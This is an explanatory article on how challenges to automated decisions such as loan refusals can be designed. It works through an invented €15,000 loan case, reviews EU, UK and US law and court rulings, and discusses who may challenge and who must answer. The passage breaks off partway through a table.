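# Contestability of automated decisions: how to specify the parties, their knowledge, the dialogue and the outcomes of a challenge

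## What it means to challenge an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or produces a score on which the decision is based. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to assess claims for benefits. Contestability is the ability of people subject to these decisions to contest, appeal or challenge them. Australia's ethics framework for artificial intelligence lists it as a principle, and the European Union's data protection law grants a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Yet Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) observe in *Conceptualising Contestability* that ethical guidelines contain little on what a challenge should look like in practice.

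Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal departments, a decision counts as automated if a system assists or replaces human judgment. A score that an officer sees before deciding meets this test, and so can a set of hand-written rules with no artificial intelligence. A program that merely enforces a statutory age limit of 18 does not. This breadth matters because most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which a person may follow or ignore, as *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out. A recommendation can affect the applicant as much as a fully automated decision. Human involvement also complicates a challenge, since the person deciding may have misused a good score or corrected a bad one.

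Many of these systems contain an opaque model, or "black box", which outsiders can observe only through its inputs and outputs. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) assume this in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, so that their proposals fit any algorithm with observable behaviour. They treat the organisation that runs the algorithm as part of the black box. Opacity can come from complexity or, as in a case from Houston, from secrecy. The Houston school district used a statistical estimate of pupils' academic growth to evaluate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the system treated its code and method as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the result (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*).

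A challenge is a request that someone review and change a decision already made, supported by grounds, which are the reasons and evidence for the request. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, the decision maker is the organisation that uses the system and is responsible for its decisions, and the reviewer is the person, body or program that rules on the challenge. Some researchers use "contestability" more widely, for instance for software that lets expert users correct a model as they work with it. That is a different design problem, because a refused applicant needs a way to appeal and may never use the system.

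### An invented loan refusal

In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a lender for a €15,000 loan. The lender's opaque model estimates the probability that she will repay at 0.58. The lender approves loans only when this estimate is above 0.65, so it refuses.

| | In the lender's file | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | not in dispute |
| Debts | €9,000 | €5,000, because she had already repaid €4,000 |
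| Employment | a seven-month gap | seven months of parental leave, which the model does not record |

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe lending decisions of this kind with a short formula. The lender approves when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the applicant's details as the lender has recorded them, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability of repayment given those details, and τ (tau) for the threshold. In the invented case p̂(x̃) is 0.58 and τ is 0.65. The marks over the letters matter. The lender has neither the true details, x, nor the true probability, p, and has to work with a record and an estimate. The threshold is a choice about how much risk of error to accept, and even a perfect estimate would leave some refused applicants who would have repaid.

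The debt figure in the applicant's file is an error in x̃, and correcting it changes the model's input. The employment gap is accurate, since she did not work for those seven months. But the lender does not know the reason for the gap, and the model has no field for it.

### Explanation, justification, recourse and challenge

Suppose the applicant asks the lender why it refused her. An explanation is an account of how or why the system reached its decision. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a credit model that estimates the risk of default, so a high score counts against the applicant. The model's base value is 0.4. Low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.8, and the lender refuses. In the invented case, the lender might explain that the recorded debts and the employment gap lowered the estimate most. That explanation could describe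 the model accurately and still leave open whether the refusal was justified.

A justification shows that the rules binding the decision maker permit the decision. Dignum and colleagues show how this differs from an explanation with the example of a loan refusal in which the system took the applicant's age into account. Age may well explain the refusal, but it does not justify it under anti-discrimination law. The lender would have to show how its use of age follows from its policy, for example from a rule that applicants must be of legal age and that the loan must end before they retire.

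Researchers disagree about whether a justification must refer to a norm from outside the system, such as a legal or ethical one. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, think it must, and they treat explanations as descriptive and justifications as normative. Tajouri and colleagues accept that distinction but think a justification succeeds when the person affected can accept the reasons. Requiring an outside norm seems safer for a challenge procedure, because a reviewer can test a decision against a written rule, while people can be manipulated into accepting reasons. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a company whose software rejects applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood might say that it hires locally to support the community, and that reason could hide discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and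 the Scope of Contestability*, apply "justification" to the broader question of whether an organisation should be using a model at all, considering the whole population it affects.

Recourse is advice on what a person can change in order to get a different decision in future. For a rejected job applicant it might be to complete one more internship. Advice of this kind presupposes that the model was right, and Huang and Grote accordingly call the setting cooperative and forward-looking. In the invented case the lender might advise the applicant to pay off €4,000 of debt and apply again. She has already done so. The advice follows sensibly from the file and is useless to her, because the file is wrong. (In official documents "recourse" often means something else, namely an avenue of appeal.)

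A challenge, by contrast, presumes that the decision was wrong. The applicant says that the lender's record overstates her debts by €4,000, offers proof of the repayment, and asks the lender to correct the figure and decide again. She is trying to change a past decision, and the lender may prefer that she fail, for example to avoid liability or a loss of trust. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from a challenge by what has to change. An applicant seeking recourse accepts that she would not have repaid and tries to change both that fact and the decision, whereas an applicant making a challenge maintains that she would have repaid all along, so only the decision has to change.

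Recourse and challenges therefore call for different information. Recourse concerns things a person can change, such as savings or qualifications. A challenge may concern things she cannot easily change, such as age or race, because a decision that depends on them may be unlawful. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual explanation (a statement of the form "if your income had been higher, you would have got the loan") can serve both purposes. They also doubt that such statements are good for finding mistakes in a file. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is too high, which may be due to a clerical error, a wrong formula or old data. A counterfactual statement about the ratio might expose the error if the bank happened to pick the right one, but it would be simpler to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct.

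*Beyond Explanation* (2026) criticises scholarship on algorithmic accountability for conflating explanation with contestation. The criticism seems fair, because an applicant can understand why they were refused and still have no way to show that the refusal was wrong.

### What a challenge process must settle

A right to challenge an automated decision does little until someone has specified who the parties are, what each of them knows, how they may argue and what follows if the challenge succeeds. These questions of parties, knowledge, dialogue and outcomes recur in researchers' lists. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons and colleagues turned features of Australian administrative law, which has decades of practice in reviewing government decisions, into questions for designers. They brainstormed these informally, so the result is only a checklist. In *Conceptualising Contestability*,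 they analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on its draft ethics framework and found many of the same questions open, including who may contest, who is accountable and what kind of review to offer. Most of the submissions came from academia and the private sector, and the people whom such decisions harmed most were poorly represented.

In the loan case, the applicant challenges the decision and the lender answers, but someone must also rule on the challenge. If the lender reviews its own decision by running the same model on the same file, it will presumably get 0.58 again.

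The applicant and the lender each lack facts that the other has. The applicant does not know that the file says €9,000, and the lender does not know about the parental leave. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision maker never recorded, although a good record does not by itself create a procedure for contesting anything.

The rules of dialogue determine what the applicant may put forward and what the lender must answer. For example, they settle whether she can raise the parental leave, which the model has no input for. Dignum and colleagues propose a formal exchange of arguments between the two sides. An institution that wanted to automate the ruling would need a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows.

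The possible outcomes of a challenge depend on the reviewer's powers. In Australia, a merits reviewer considers the facts, law and policy and can make a new decision. A court on judicial review can only consider whether the process was lawful, and may send the case back to the original decision maker, in which case a loan applicant would still need a new decision from the lender.

A survey by Sarah Myers West, summarised by Lyons and colleagues, offers some evidence of what happens when organisations leave these matters vague. She asked 519 social media users about the removal of their content. Many of the 230 who appealed had difficulty. Some found no instructions for appealing, and others never got a reply. Another 245 did not appeal, in some cases because they did not know how or did not expect a response. Losing a loan is more serious than losing a post, and a lender's procedure could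 have the same gaps.

### The components of a contestable system

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, describe the machinery that a challenge requires. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers a way of dividing up the problem and no test of a working system. The system under challenge has three components:

- a model, M, which computes an output for each input
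- an explanation method, E, which gives an account of the model or of a particular output
- a redress method, R, which puts right whatever the challenge has shown to be wrong.

The challenger has a ground generator, G, which is some way of producing grounds. For a human challenger, G may be just her own knowledge and a folder of bank statements, but the challenger can also be a software system. Both sides also need a method of interaction, I, which could be ordinary conversation or a structured format.

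In the loan case, M produces the 0.58 and E produces whatever reasons the lender gives. G produces the proof of repayment and the evidence of parental leave, I delivers them to the lender, and R corrects the record or changes the model. The scheme covers knowledge, dialogue and outcomes reasonably well. It covers the parties less fully, since it has a challenger and a challenged system but no separate reviewer. Leofante and colleagues say they kept to two parties for simplicity, and mention a regulator as a possible third.

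They then distinguish three targets of a challenge:

- (A) the output for one particular input
- (B) the reasoning by which the model got from that input to that output
- (C) the model as a whole.

Their example is a small lending model made of explicit rules. It gives a loan to anyone in continuous employment, defined as having a job and having taken no career breaks, and refuses everyone else. A refused applicant who has taken breaks can object to the refusal itself (A), perhaps with evidence that an employer encouraged the breaks for training. She can also object to how the rules handled her (B), because they count parental leave against her. A bank manager or regulator who notices how strictly the model defines continuous employment might object to the model without reference to any applicant (C).

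What E must include depends on the target of the challenge. An applicant can contest an output without any explanation, although having one gives her more to work with. To contest the reasoning, she needs an explanation of the steps the model took in her case, and to contest the model as a whole, she needs an explanation of its general behaviour.

This is difficult with an opaque model. Common explanation methods show which details influenced the output, or which changes would have reversed it. Leofante and colleagues accept that such explanations cannot always give a person grounds to challenge the reasoning, because they do not show how the model combined the details. They also want explanations to be faithful to the model's true reasoning, but outsiders have few ways to check this. Dignum and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by instead dividing what can be challenged into input,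 algorithm and output. Under their scheme, a person can challenge the algorithm as unfair, inconsistent or contrary to policy without seeing how it works.

The schemes also differ on wrong data. Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to an input as trivial, because correcting an input leaves the model unchanged. That makes sense for researchers interested in revising models, but the €4,000 may be the applicant's best ground for a challenge. It is a matter of fact that she can prove with documents, and the lender can rerun the model on the corrected figure without examining the model's internals.

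If the gap was due to parental leave, her challenge is less simple because there is no wrong entry to correct. She could contest the refusal and offer the leave as evidence for the lender to weigh outside the model. She could contest how the model treated the gap, if she can find that out. Or she, or a regulator, could contest the model because it cannot distinguish parental leave from unemployment. A successful objection to the refusal might get a loan for her alone, while a successful objection to the model would oblige the lender to change how it treats everyone who has taken parental leave.

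## What the law already requires

A lender that uses a computer to refuse an applicant owes her legal duties. In the European Union, these come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data, and from a consumer credit directive. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of the GDPR rules, and the United States relies on older credit laws. The invented lender is in the EU, so its minimum duties start with the GDPR.

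### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as one example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this right as a prohibition in principle, which binds a lender even if no applicant invokes it.

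An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must secure the same rights and include measures to correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination.

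This settles the parties in outline. The applicant challenges, the lender answers, and a person on the lender's side must intervene. Article 22 does not require that person to be independent of the team that set the threshold, or to have authority to overturn the refusal. In the dialogue, the applicant may express her "point of view", but the article lists no grounds that the lender must answer. Article 12 gives the lender one month, extendable by two in complex cases, to tell her what it has done about her request. If it has done nothing, it must give its reasons within the first month. No provision states when a challenge should succeed or what the lender must then do.

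Other GDPR rights partly fill this gap. Under Article 16, the applicant can require the lender to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding her own statement. This covers the overstated debt and arguably the missing reason for the employment gap, but Article 16 does not oblige the lender to reassess her application.

She can also complain to the national data protection authority or go to court. SCHUFA argued that a court hearing an appeal against an authority's decision may check only whether the authority handled the complaint properly. The CJEU disagreed and required full judicial review. But the authority and the court would examine whether the lender complied with data protection law, and they could find that it did without considering whether she would have repaid.

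### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from a credit agency, which makes it unclear whose decision the applicant should contest. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will meet their payments and supplies it to banks and other customers. A lender refused a loan to a woman named in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

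On SCHUFA's view, the agency had not taken an automated decision and so owed OQ no explanation of one. The bank could not have explained the score either, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates it. The CJEU avoided leaving OQ with nobody to ask by treating the score itself as a decision. It held that "decision" is a broad concept that can include a calculated probability, and that the calculation was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, since the German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

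A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship website, stresses that the ruling depends on this factual finding. The ruling applies where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several might fall outside it. An applicant would struggle to prove that the bank relied on the score more heavily, since the bank holds the records of how often low scores lead to refusals.

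The hypothetical lender runs its own model and applies a fixed threshold, so its refusal is an automated decision under Article 22 unless an officer genuinely considered the application. If the score of 0.58 had come from an agency whose scores the lender follows, the applicant could contest it with the agency. The agency could correct the debt figure and recalculate the score, but only the lender could give her the loan.

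### What the lender has to explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data. If an organisation has taken an automated decision about them, they are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU considered how much information an organisation must give in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score suggesting very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that CK had not received enough information. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment.

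An expert appointed by a second Austrian court thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

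The CJEU held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. She must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

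Huang and Grote object that statements about how different data would have changed a result are a poor way to find mistakes in a file. Their objection applies to the suggestion in the judgment, but it is partly met because the right to see the data and check their accuracy is separate from the right to an explanation. The invented applicant would learn from her data that the file records €9,000, and from the explanation that the debts and the employment gap counted against her. She would still have to trust that the explanation matched the calculation the lender had run, and CK had good reason to doubt the explanation she was given.

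A lender may object that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU held that the lender must then give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever this would compromise a trade secret. In a dispute like the one in Houston, an official or judge would at least see the disputed material. But the procedure can be slow. CK got this ruling more than five years after the first Austrian court found in her favour.

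### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 was still unamended in December 2026, but the EU was negotiating changes that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital regulation. One change concerns the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. Under a recital in a June 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, a lender could automate a loan decision that a human could also take. The draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), thus rejects a stricter reading that lenders could hardly satisfy, in which automation is "necessary" only if no human could take the decision. The lender should still choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated solutions.

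The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text because it appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two European Parliament committees also largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, after which the two will negotiate.

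Changes to the right of access could matter as much for people who want to bring a challenge. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a trade union institute's criticism of the package and notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Organisations can already charge for or refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Council of the EU's June draft adds examples of abuse, including offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. A refused loan applicant who offered to drop her access request if the lender reconsidered might fit that description, so she would be wise to keep that request separate from her request for reconsideration.

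### Reviews under the consumer credit directive

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) is more specific about loans. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 20 November 2025. States have little freedom to depart from the directive on the matters it covers, but a loan applicant must rely on her own country's statute. If her country is late in adopting one, her position is weaker, because a person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. A lender should check the national text before it writes a procedure.

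The directive's rights apply whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. This is a much lower threshold than "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender cannot avoid these rights by having an officer confirm the model's result. When the lender rejects an application, it must inform the consumer without delay and, where applicable, tell her that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

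Article 18(8) then gives her the right to human intervention, which has three parts:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- an opportunity to express her own point of view
- a review by the lender of both the assessment and the decision.

The directive also sets norms that the assessment can be tested against. The lender must use relevant and accurate information and verify it appropriately, where necessary with independent documents. It must also document and keep that information and its assessment procedures. In the invented example, the lender's figure of €9,000 fails the accuracy requirement. The applicant would have to argue that her employment gap is not relevant because it was due to parental leave. Because the directive bars health data from the assessment, she would do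 better to prove the leave with a letter from her employer than with medical records.

For her, this specifies more of the process than Article 22 does. The lender must review the decision as well as talk to her about it. But Article 18 does not require the reviewer to be independent of the original decision, and it sets no deadline for the review. Member states must also provide for out-of-court dispute resolution, which could give her an outside reviewer.

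The law also leaves open whether she gets the loan once the debt is corrected. Under Article 18(6), the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay, and the new estimate might still fall below the threshold. If the lender does lend after a review, it cannot later cancel the agreement on the ground that it carried out the assessment incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information.

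### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask the organisation using an AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision about her and the main elements of that decision. The article applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part.

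Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It will often add little to the credit directive when a loan is refused, but it could matter more to a job applicant whom a manager rejected on the basis of a score. The article identifies the parties and gives the affected person some knowledge through an explanation, but no right to reply to that explanation or to obtain a review.

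The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems of this kind, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026). The legislative tracker Digital Policy Alert lists Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people that they are using such a system on them, among the provisions with new fixed dates. Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations, so it may already apply, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. A lender that already gives the explanation required by the credit directive would face little risk under either reading.

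### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. It lifted the general prohibition on fully automated decisions, except those involving sensitive data such as health records. A British lender can therefore automate refusals without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

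In return, the lender must have safeguards that inform the applicant about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. This test makes it harder for a lender to escape the rules by having an employee approve whatever the model outputs. Ministers can add detail by regulation.

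A separate UK duty, in force since June 2026, requires organisations to provide a way to complain about their use of personal data. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, respond without undue delay and report the outcome. Only the acknowledgement has a fixed deadline. As in the EU, the law does not specify when the human reviewer must reverse the decision.

### The United States

American law treats the reasons for a credit refusal separately from the accuracy of the data behind it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The lender must send this "adverse-action notice" whether a person or a model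 made the decision. The notice does not give her a right to make the lender review the decision, although the Act separately allows applicants to sue for discrimination.

If the lender relied on a credit agency's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency, disclose any credit score it used, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. When she disputes an entry, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days. It must correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify. If the dispute remains unresolved, she can add a short statement to her file.

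If the €9,000 had come from a credit agency in the United States, the applicant would have a clear procedure for removing it. She could also ask the agency to send the correction to lenders that had recently received the report. But these provisions would not require the lender that refused her to reconsider, and she might have to apply again. The procedure would help less with her parental leave.

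### Rules, standards and substantive rights

Legal scholars compare rights to contest along two axes. The first runs from detailed rules, which prescribe steps and deadlines, to open standards such as "suitable measures", which leave the organisation to design the process. The second separates laws that provide only a procedure from those that also provide a substantive right, which entitles a correct challenger to a particular result.

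Laws from other fields show how the axes combine. The American procedure for disputed credit card charges combines a detailed rule with a substantive right. It defines a billing error, gives the customer 60 days to report it, and requires the card company to correct it if the customer is right. The American procedure for restoring online material removed over copyright is also detailed, but it mostly regulates the exchange of notices and leaves the merits to a court. Europe's "right to be forgotten" gives people a substantive right to have certain search results removed, but under an open standard that requires the search company to weigh each request against the public interest.

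The laws on loan refusals fall in different places:

| Law | Rule or standard | Procedure or substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Open standard, with a general deadline for replies | Mainly procedure once an exception to the ban applies |
| EU credit directive, Article 18 | In between: it lists the consumer's rights but not how to conduct a review | Procedure, supported by a duty to use accurate information |
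| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Open standard | A right to an explanation only |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Open standard that ministers can make more detailed | Procedure |
| US adverse-action notices | Detailed rule | A right to reasons only |
| US credit-file disputes | Detailed rule | Substantive right to correction or deletion |

Open standards suit challenges that legislators could not foresee, such as one about a model with no field for parental leave. But they also let a lender choose a process that is cheap and rarely changes anything, and an applicant will find it hard to show that such a process breaks the law. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, and a large lender can apply them consistently to thousands of cases, but they cover only the disputes their drafters had in mind.

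Only one procedure in the table has both a detailed rule and a clear substantive right, and it concerns errors in a file. This is probably because the parties can check a repaid debt against documents, which lets legislators specify in advance what should follow. Nobody can say beforehand how much a seven-month gap should count, so for that kind of dispute a lender, or a regulator that wants more certainty, has to supply the standard that the statutes leave out.

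### Why transparency does not create a way to challenge

A lender fulfils a duty of transparency by providing information. A challenge begins when the applicant responds to that information, and someone must have a duty to consider her response and the power to change the decision. Accountability in this sense is a relation between parties, and publishing every detail of the lender's model would not by itself create that relation.

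Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts and employment gap, and she replies that her debts are €5,000, enclosing proof of repayment. The law that applies determines how her reply must be handled. If the lender only has to give reasons, as with an American adverse-action notice, it can ignore her reply. Under the EU credit directive, it must review its assessment and decision, but it might then repeat the refusal without saying what it made of her evidence. In an American credit-file dispute, the credit reporting agency must investigate and remove an entry that it cannot verify.

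CK and the credit company argued for years about what information she should receive, but even with a perfect explanation she would not have got the phone contract.

Some transparency is meant for regulators rather than applicants. The technical documentation a company prepares for a regulator may help the regulator find a fault in the model, but the applicant may never see the documentation or learn that the fault affected her.

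## Choosing who may challenge, who answers and who decides

Research on algorithmic accountability often relies on a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) uses this definition to organise a review of 242 articles, 93 of which form its core. A forum can be a court, an auditor, a body of professional peers or a single citizen. One automated system may have several actors and several forums, and each forum needs its own kind of explanation.

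A refused loan applicant only partly fits the definition of a forum, because she can question the lender but cannot pass a binding judgement on it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) still counts her as a member of the forum, because people harmed by someone's blameworthy action are almost always entitled to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats the public as a party separate from the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm. On both accounts, a procedure that lets the applicant ask questions must still name someone else who can decide.

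Dignum and colleagues start from the same relationship and name three roles. Representatives are the actor, because they are responsible for changing the algorithm. Beneficiaries are the decision subjects, who may appeal. Third parties have authority to audit the algorithm. Appeals lead to local changes, which in the loan case might mean a new decision for one applicant. Audits lead to global changes, which might mean a new rule for everyone with a gap in employment.

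Their scheme has no separate reviewer. The two sides exchange arguments until one cannot give a strong enough reply, which works only if someone has already decided which arguments are stronger. A lender that adopted the scheme would therefore have to add a reviewer or write very complete rules.

### Who may bring a challenge

The applicant is the obvious challenger. She knows that she repaid €4,000 and why she was out of work. She also has the documents and bears the loss if nobody acts. But a procedure that depends on the applicant alone works badly for applicants with little time, money or confidence.

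Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a 2024 study of how people respond when an agency refuses them housing assistance. The researchers interviewed 44 people in the urban north-east of the United States and in rural South India: applicants, agency staff, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. They chose decisions made without algorithms because they wanted to learn from how people already contest refusals.

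Applicants needed to know why the agency had refused them, but knowing this was not enough to contest the decision. Some were afraid to do so or had no access to legal knowledge. Those who reached an official might not speak in a way the official found convincing, and in India officials might ignore them.

Intermediaries made challenges possible by helping applicants feel safer, working with them on effective appeals and pressing agencies to respond. Many American applicants did not know whom to call for such help, while in India charity workers went door to door. The researchers suggest that a system ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, instead of only giving them a phone number.

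The study gives a lender good reason to let helpers take part in a challenge, although its 44 interviews cannot show how much a helper improves the chance of success, and many loan applicants are less vulnerable than the people in the study. If the lender accepts challenges only through the applicant's own online account, for example, a debt adviser cannot act for her. The adviser will need to see her file, so the lender should ask for her written permission, but a long identity check for every adviser would make it too hard for them to help.

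In the 65 Australian policy submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, several submitters also wanted government bodies, lawyers and other groups to be able to contest a decision on someone's behalf. Some wanted class actions too, since an automated system is more likely to affect people as members of a group and a shared case costs each of them less. Lyons and colleagues selected the submissions from 116 published ones by searching for words such as "appeal", "redress" or "remedy", and grouped the views by theme, so their results show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

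Australia's "robodebt" shows how a faulty system can stay in use when people mostly challenge its decisions one by one. Over four years, the government automatically raised debts against welfare recipients by matching their benefit payments with their tax returns. The law required the government to prove a debt, but officials sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. Some people won at a tribunal, partly because of faults that affected the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. By then, many people had still not contested their debts.

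A group challenge suits a fault that affects many people, which in the loan case could be the missing field for parental leave. It would do little about the €4,000, which concerns one file, and an applicant who needs a loan this month cannot wait for a class action. In *From Stem to Stern*, a proposal for a research workshop, Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024) point out that research has concentrated on individuals and ask how communities could contest a system together. One of their examples is the 2020 British dispute over an algorithm that set school exam grades, in which students protested in the streets with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me."

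A regulator or auditor can act without waiting for a complaint and can examine thousands of files together, which is how most discrimination is discovered. But it may never open the applicant's file, and its work will not necessarily get her a loan. Regulators and individual appeals therefore complement each other. However, Lyons and colleagues cite a finding by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that governments have pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist oversight.

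The information commissioner of the state of Victoria went further than most and suggested that people whom an algorithm may affect in future should also be able to contest it. Someone planning parental leave could then object to the lender's model before applying. Allowing this for every kind of challenge would invite many hypothetical complaints. A lender could reasonably let prospective applicants object only to the model as a whole, and require challenges to a particular refusal to come from the applicant or her helper.

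### Who must answer when several companies are involved

The invented lender runs its own model, so it is clear who has to answer, but many lenders buy a score from a credit agency or a model from a software vendor. For such cases, Wieringa draws on the literature to distinguish who is responsible for harm when a system works correctly from who is responsible when it does not. The lender chose the threshold of 0.65, so it should answer for the good applicants it refuses even when the system works correctly. If the debt figure is wrong, whoever supplied it may have caused the error.

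The cause of a fault can be hard to find. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how companies now assemble software from services that other companies control. A lender might send an applicant's details to a vendor's server and receive a score, while the vendor rents its computers from a third company and takes data from a fourth. Each company may know little about those even one or two steps away, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A fault in the vendor's model passes to all its customers, who may notice only that something looks odd and be unable to tell where it began.

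Unequal bargaining power makes this worse. A small lender may be unable to operate without its provider, while a large provider has enough customers to lose one. The lender may therefore have to accept a standard contract that gives it no right to an explanation.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that components can interact to create a risk that no single supplier caused. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated firm that uses the system. EU data protection law already allows several companies to be responsible for processing someone's data, as joint controllers if they have common interests in the processing or as separate controllers if their interests diverge.

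Shared responsibility may be fair to the companies, but it can leave an applicant with nobody who will deal with her complaint. OQ faced that risk when she questioned her SCHUFA score. Cobbe and colleagues warn that holding the wrong actor to account undermines the purpose of accountability, but they offer no concrete procedure for avoiding that mistake.

A workable answer is to separate the duty to respond to the applicant from the duty to pay for the mistake. The lender should respond to every challenge to its refusal, whatever the cause, because only the lender can make a new decision. It can then recover costs from its suppliers under their contracts. This agrees with a submission by a group of Australian academics, who wanted accountability to fall on those with "the power to do something about the problem".

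The obvious objection is that a lender cannot justify a score it does not understand. It would have to secure the necessary information before it signs a contract, with a deadline for the supplier's reply. If the supplier still refuses to explain a disputed score, the lender should decide the challenge without that score. Suppose the lender had bought both its data and its model:

| Possible fault | Who can investigate it | Who can correct it |
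|---|---|---|
| The credit agency still lists €9,000 of debt | The agency, using the applicant's proof of repayment | The agency corrects its record, then the lender decides again |
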